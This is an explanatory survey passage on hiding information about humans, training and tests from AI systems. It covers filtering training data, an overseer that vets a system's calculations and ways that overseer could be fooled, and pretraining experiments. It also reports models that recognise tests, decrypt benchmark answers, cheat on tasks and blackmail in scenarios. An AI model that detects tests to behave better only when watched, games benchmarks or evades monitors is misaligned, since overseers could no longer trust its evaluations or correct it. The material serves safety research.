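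Cam Tice of the research group Geodesic recommends a narrower filter in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026), covering specific training environments, tests and methods of oversight. Tice is confident that this would be somewhat useful, but says that the case rests heavily on intuition and that Geodesic is still running experiments. Models seem to use this kind of knowledge. Tice cites reports that GLM-5.3, unprompted, considered how its actions might affect its later behaviour through training, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how one training algorithm strengthens some behaviours.

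A filter that removes only the details of a test is more likely to work than one that removes general facts about people. The details of a test are subjective secrets that appear in few documents, while general facts about people are objective secrets, with clues in almost any text. Kutasov and colleagues took advantage of this by experimenting on models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so the models could not have read about them.

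### Limiting what a system may calculate

Removing documents doesn't stop a system from working out what they contained, so researchers have also considered limiting its calculations. Suppose a system is looking for a cure for cancer and a person will approve or reject its plan. The developers want it to think hard about cancer without learning how to win that person's approval by means other than a good plan.

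In this scheme, the system has to ask an overseer, itself a computer program, before it runs any substantial calculation. Let K be the list of results so far, H the answers the person would give to various plans, and X the calculation the system wants to run, with result x. The overseer allows X only if

P(H | K, X = x)

is not much more precise or accurate than P(H | K), where P stands for the overseer's own predictions. The overseer is at least as good at predicting as the system. So if the system could use the permitted results to predict the person, the overseer could too, and it would have noticed its predictions improving and refused.

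This resembles a privacy budget, since both limit how much an answer can change somebody's beliefs. But leaving one person out of a census hardly affects the totals, whereas almost anything useful to people contains information about what they will approve. A plan for a cure that someone would accept shows what kind of plan they accept. Even a faster method for a standard piece of algebra would help to predict people, because it helps with nearly every kind of prediction. An overseer strict enough to block everything that helps to predict people would leave the system unable to do its job.

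Refusals can also reveal information, as they did in the salary database. When the overseer blocks a calculation, the system learns that the result would have been informative about the person. As the list of results grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and with that time it may find that old results which once revealed nothing now reveal a good deal in combination. It can't withdraw them. The rule also fails if the overseer already understands the person perfectly, because no result could improve its predictions and it would approve everything.

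Worse, an approved calculation could itself be a capable AI program. It could search for mistakes in the overseer's predictions and lead the system through a series of calculations that look harmless but are not.

Even if the scheme worked, a system could harm people without understanding them. It could destroy a city while knowing very little about its residents. A simple program with plenty of data on what people click could find ways to manipulate them without any single calculation that an overseer would recognise as a model of a person.

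### Fixed secrets and a learner that improves

The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a related idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Developers often train a system by having people judge its answers. The system might learn to answer honestly or to predict what the judges would say, and both could earn the same reward during training. If it knew too little about people to predict their judgments, honesty might be easier to learn.

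Christiano doubts that anyone could keep an AI system too ignorant of people to predict its judges. People made most of the objects and documents it is likely to encounter, and it could learn from these how people divide up the world and which ideas come naturally to them. It could learn still more from the judges' questions and the answers they reward. He thinks a moderate leak might be harmless, but he would be uncomfortable relying on that.

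His more general objection is that this approach is a form of "security through obscurity", because its safety depends on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from a learner that keeps improving. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security should not depend on a secret like this.

Cryptographers also depend on a secret, the key, but a random key leaves no clues elsewhere and its owner can replace it. Adding one binary digit to a well-designed key doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to try and adds almost no work for the owner, so the owner can stay ahead as computers get faster. Human psychology, by contrast, doesn't get harder to predict as AI improves.

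Christiano hopes developers can make the training process too complicated for a system to predict by adding other AI models to it. As the system improves, developers can use better models, so they become harder to predict too. He compares this to hiding a key or giving the defender more computing power, rather than hiding how a lock works.

It would also be hard to confirm that a system didn't know the forbidden facts. One suggestion in the discussion of Christiano's post is to train the system against an adversary that tries to extract them from its internal activity. This works when the forbidden fact is a random number, because the experimenters know the number and the adversary doesn't, and they can repeat the experiment with a new number each time. They can't vary human psychology in the same way. An adversary that already knows about people might supply the facts itself, and one that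 knows too little might miss them.

Hiding information about people would remove some specific reasons Christiano had given for expecting dishonest answers, and he says he might come back to the approach if everything else failed.

### Usefulness and human oversight

Other critics think the approach would sacrifice too much usefulness even if it worked. A system could do an enormous number of things, and people want only a few of them. Any information that picks those out is information about people. A rule against large side effects excludes some bad actions while revealing little about anyone. But a system that can help with most of what people want has to know a great deal about them, whether or not anyone intended it to contain a human model. A company that kept its systems ignorant would probably lose customers to one that didn't. On this view, research into ignorant systems is useful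 mainly if developers agree to limit themselves, or if one developer is far enough ahead to limit itself and still compete.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't clear how to use a system without human models well, and that even puzzles reveal something about the people who set them. Their transit example has the same difficulty, since a transit system has to carry passengers.

Keeping a system ignorant of its overseers also rules out judging how it reasons. Developers can judge a system by its results alone, such as whether it wins at Go or predicts a protein shape that a laboratory can confirm, or they can also judge its reasoning, rewarding steps that make sense and rejecting ones that look dangerous. Judging the reasoning might catch a system that reaches good results by bad means, but every judgment teaches the system something about its judges. Developers who avoid this to keep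 a system ignorant may end up with one whose reasoning they can't follow.

Supporters reply that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation, not to keep a system completely ignorant. Most useful concepts reflect human interests, and a system without them might be able to discuss little except fundamental physics. But a system can know what a bridge is for without knowing how to deceive an inspector.

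Supporters also argue that partial ignorance may be enough for the first very capable systems, whose developers will have the least experience and perhaps the most pressure to hurry. A system limited to science and engineering might invent tools that make later systems safer. Some critics agree that directing AI towards physics is better than directing it towards sales and marketing. But they doubt that this would be enough, because a system with its own goals that was far more capable than people would have reason to learn about people and might do so quickly.

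The best argument for keeping a system ignorant of people is that it could make the system easier to monitor. Overseers may find it fairly easy to tell whether a system is thinking about molecules or people, but it is probably much harder to tell whether a system thinking about people means to help or manipulate them. If the system has no reason to think about people at all, any sign that it is doing so is a warning. This partly answers Christiano, because the overseers are watching for the ignorance to end instead of assuming that it will last. But the argument applies to a system that models only molecules, not to a language model whose training data leaves out a few forums. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves say that developers should model people very well or not at all, and should decide early which to do.

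### How text about AI affects a model's behaviour

Removing text about AI might change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Much writing about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on it might learn to expect an AI to behave that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One had ordinary data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile machines, about 9 per cent of the data in the main stage of training. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of documents written by language models, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

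Each model then answered thousands of questions that described a situation and offered two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the percentage of bad actions chosen before any training as an assistant:

| Training data | Questions matched by the new documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
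| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

Removing the text helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The ordinary model picked the bad action 45 per cent of the time, which doesn't show much of a preference for misbehaving, since choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

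The differences shrank after the researchers trained all four models as assistants, but the good examples still had an effect. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that including examples of bad behaviour early in training may make the behaviour easier to train away. Their good examples often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, whereas the filtered model was trained on almost no text about such choices.

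*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) also found that adding text worked better than removing it. The researchers inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about a tenth of the training documents, including all those a classifier had marked as harmful. Models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on this data followed the values more closely and resisted harmful requests better than a model trained without the harmful documents. The filter removed harmful text in general, so the results are weaker evidence about removing discussion of AI.

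The two studies reached different results about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from examples added in the last tenth of training or even later. Minder and colleagues found that comments added late were enough to improve resistance to harmful requests, but only comments present from the start improved the models' choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas.

Anthropic has evidence from much larger models. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude probably learned from science fiction how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In a test of sabotage that used a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail in another test from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers didn't try removing science fiction from the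 training data.

These experiments measured what models were inclined to do. The models Tice and colleagues trained were too weak to carry out a deception, so the results don't show whether ignorance of oversight would make a capable model worse at deceiving. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because those discussions could help a model infer when someone is reading its reasoning.

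### Models that recognise tests

One of the most valuable facts a developer could hide from a model is whether it is being tested, but recent models are increasingly good at working this out. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The scores ranged from 76 to 89 per cent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The models were asked directly, and might not have considered the question unprompted.

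Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do within a few months. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that recognised a web-search test and decrypted its answers.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of them. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed,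 or whether the behaviour got better or worse.

In an experiment by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, but if the result is typical, a developer who told Fable 5.2 it was being tested would greatly underestimate how often it cheats.

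OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real-use decisions. It found a gap in the other direction, with all six doing worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

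This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence described what the benchmark measured. If so, developers should worry less about hiding that a test is a test and more about what the model infers the test is measuring. Leaving the model to infer the purpose also carries a risk, because a wrong inference can make a safe model look unsafe.

Filtering can keep the contents of a particular test out of training, but a model can recognise a test it has never read about if the situation looks artificial. Removing papers about testing wouldn't remove the clues in the test itself. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use, but they will have to keep improving them as models get better at recognising them.

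The alternative to keeping tests secret is a model that behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude. If a model did behave this way, secrecy would hardly matter. To check this, developers need to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to do.
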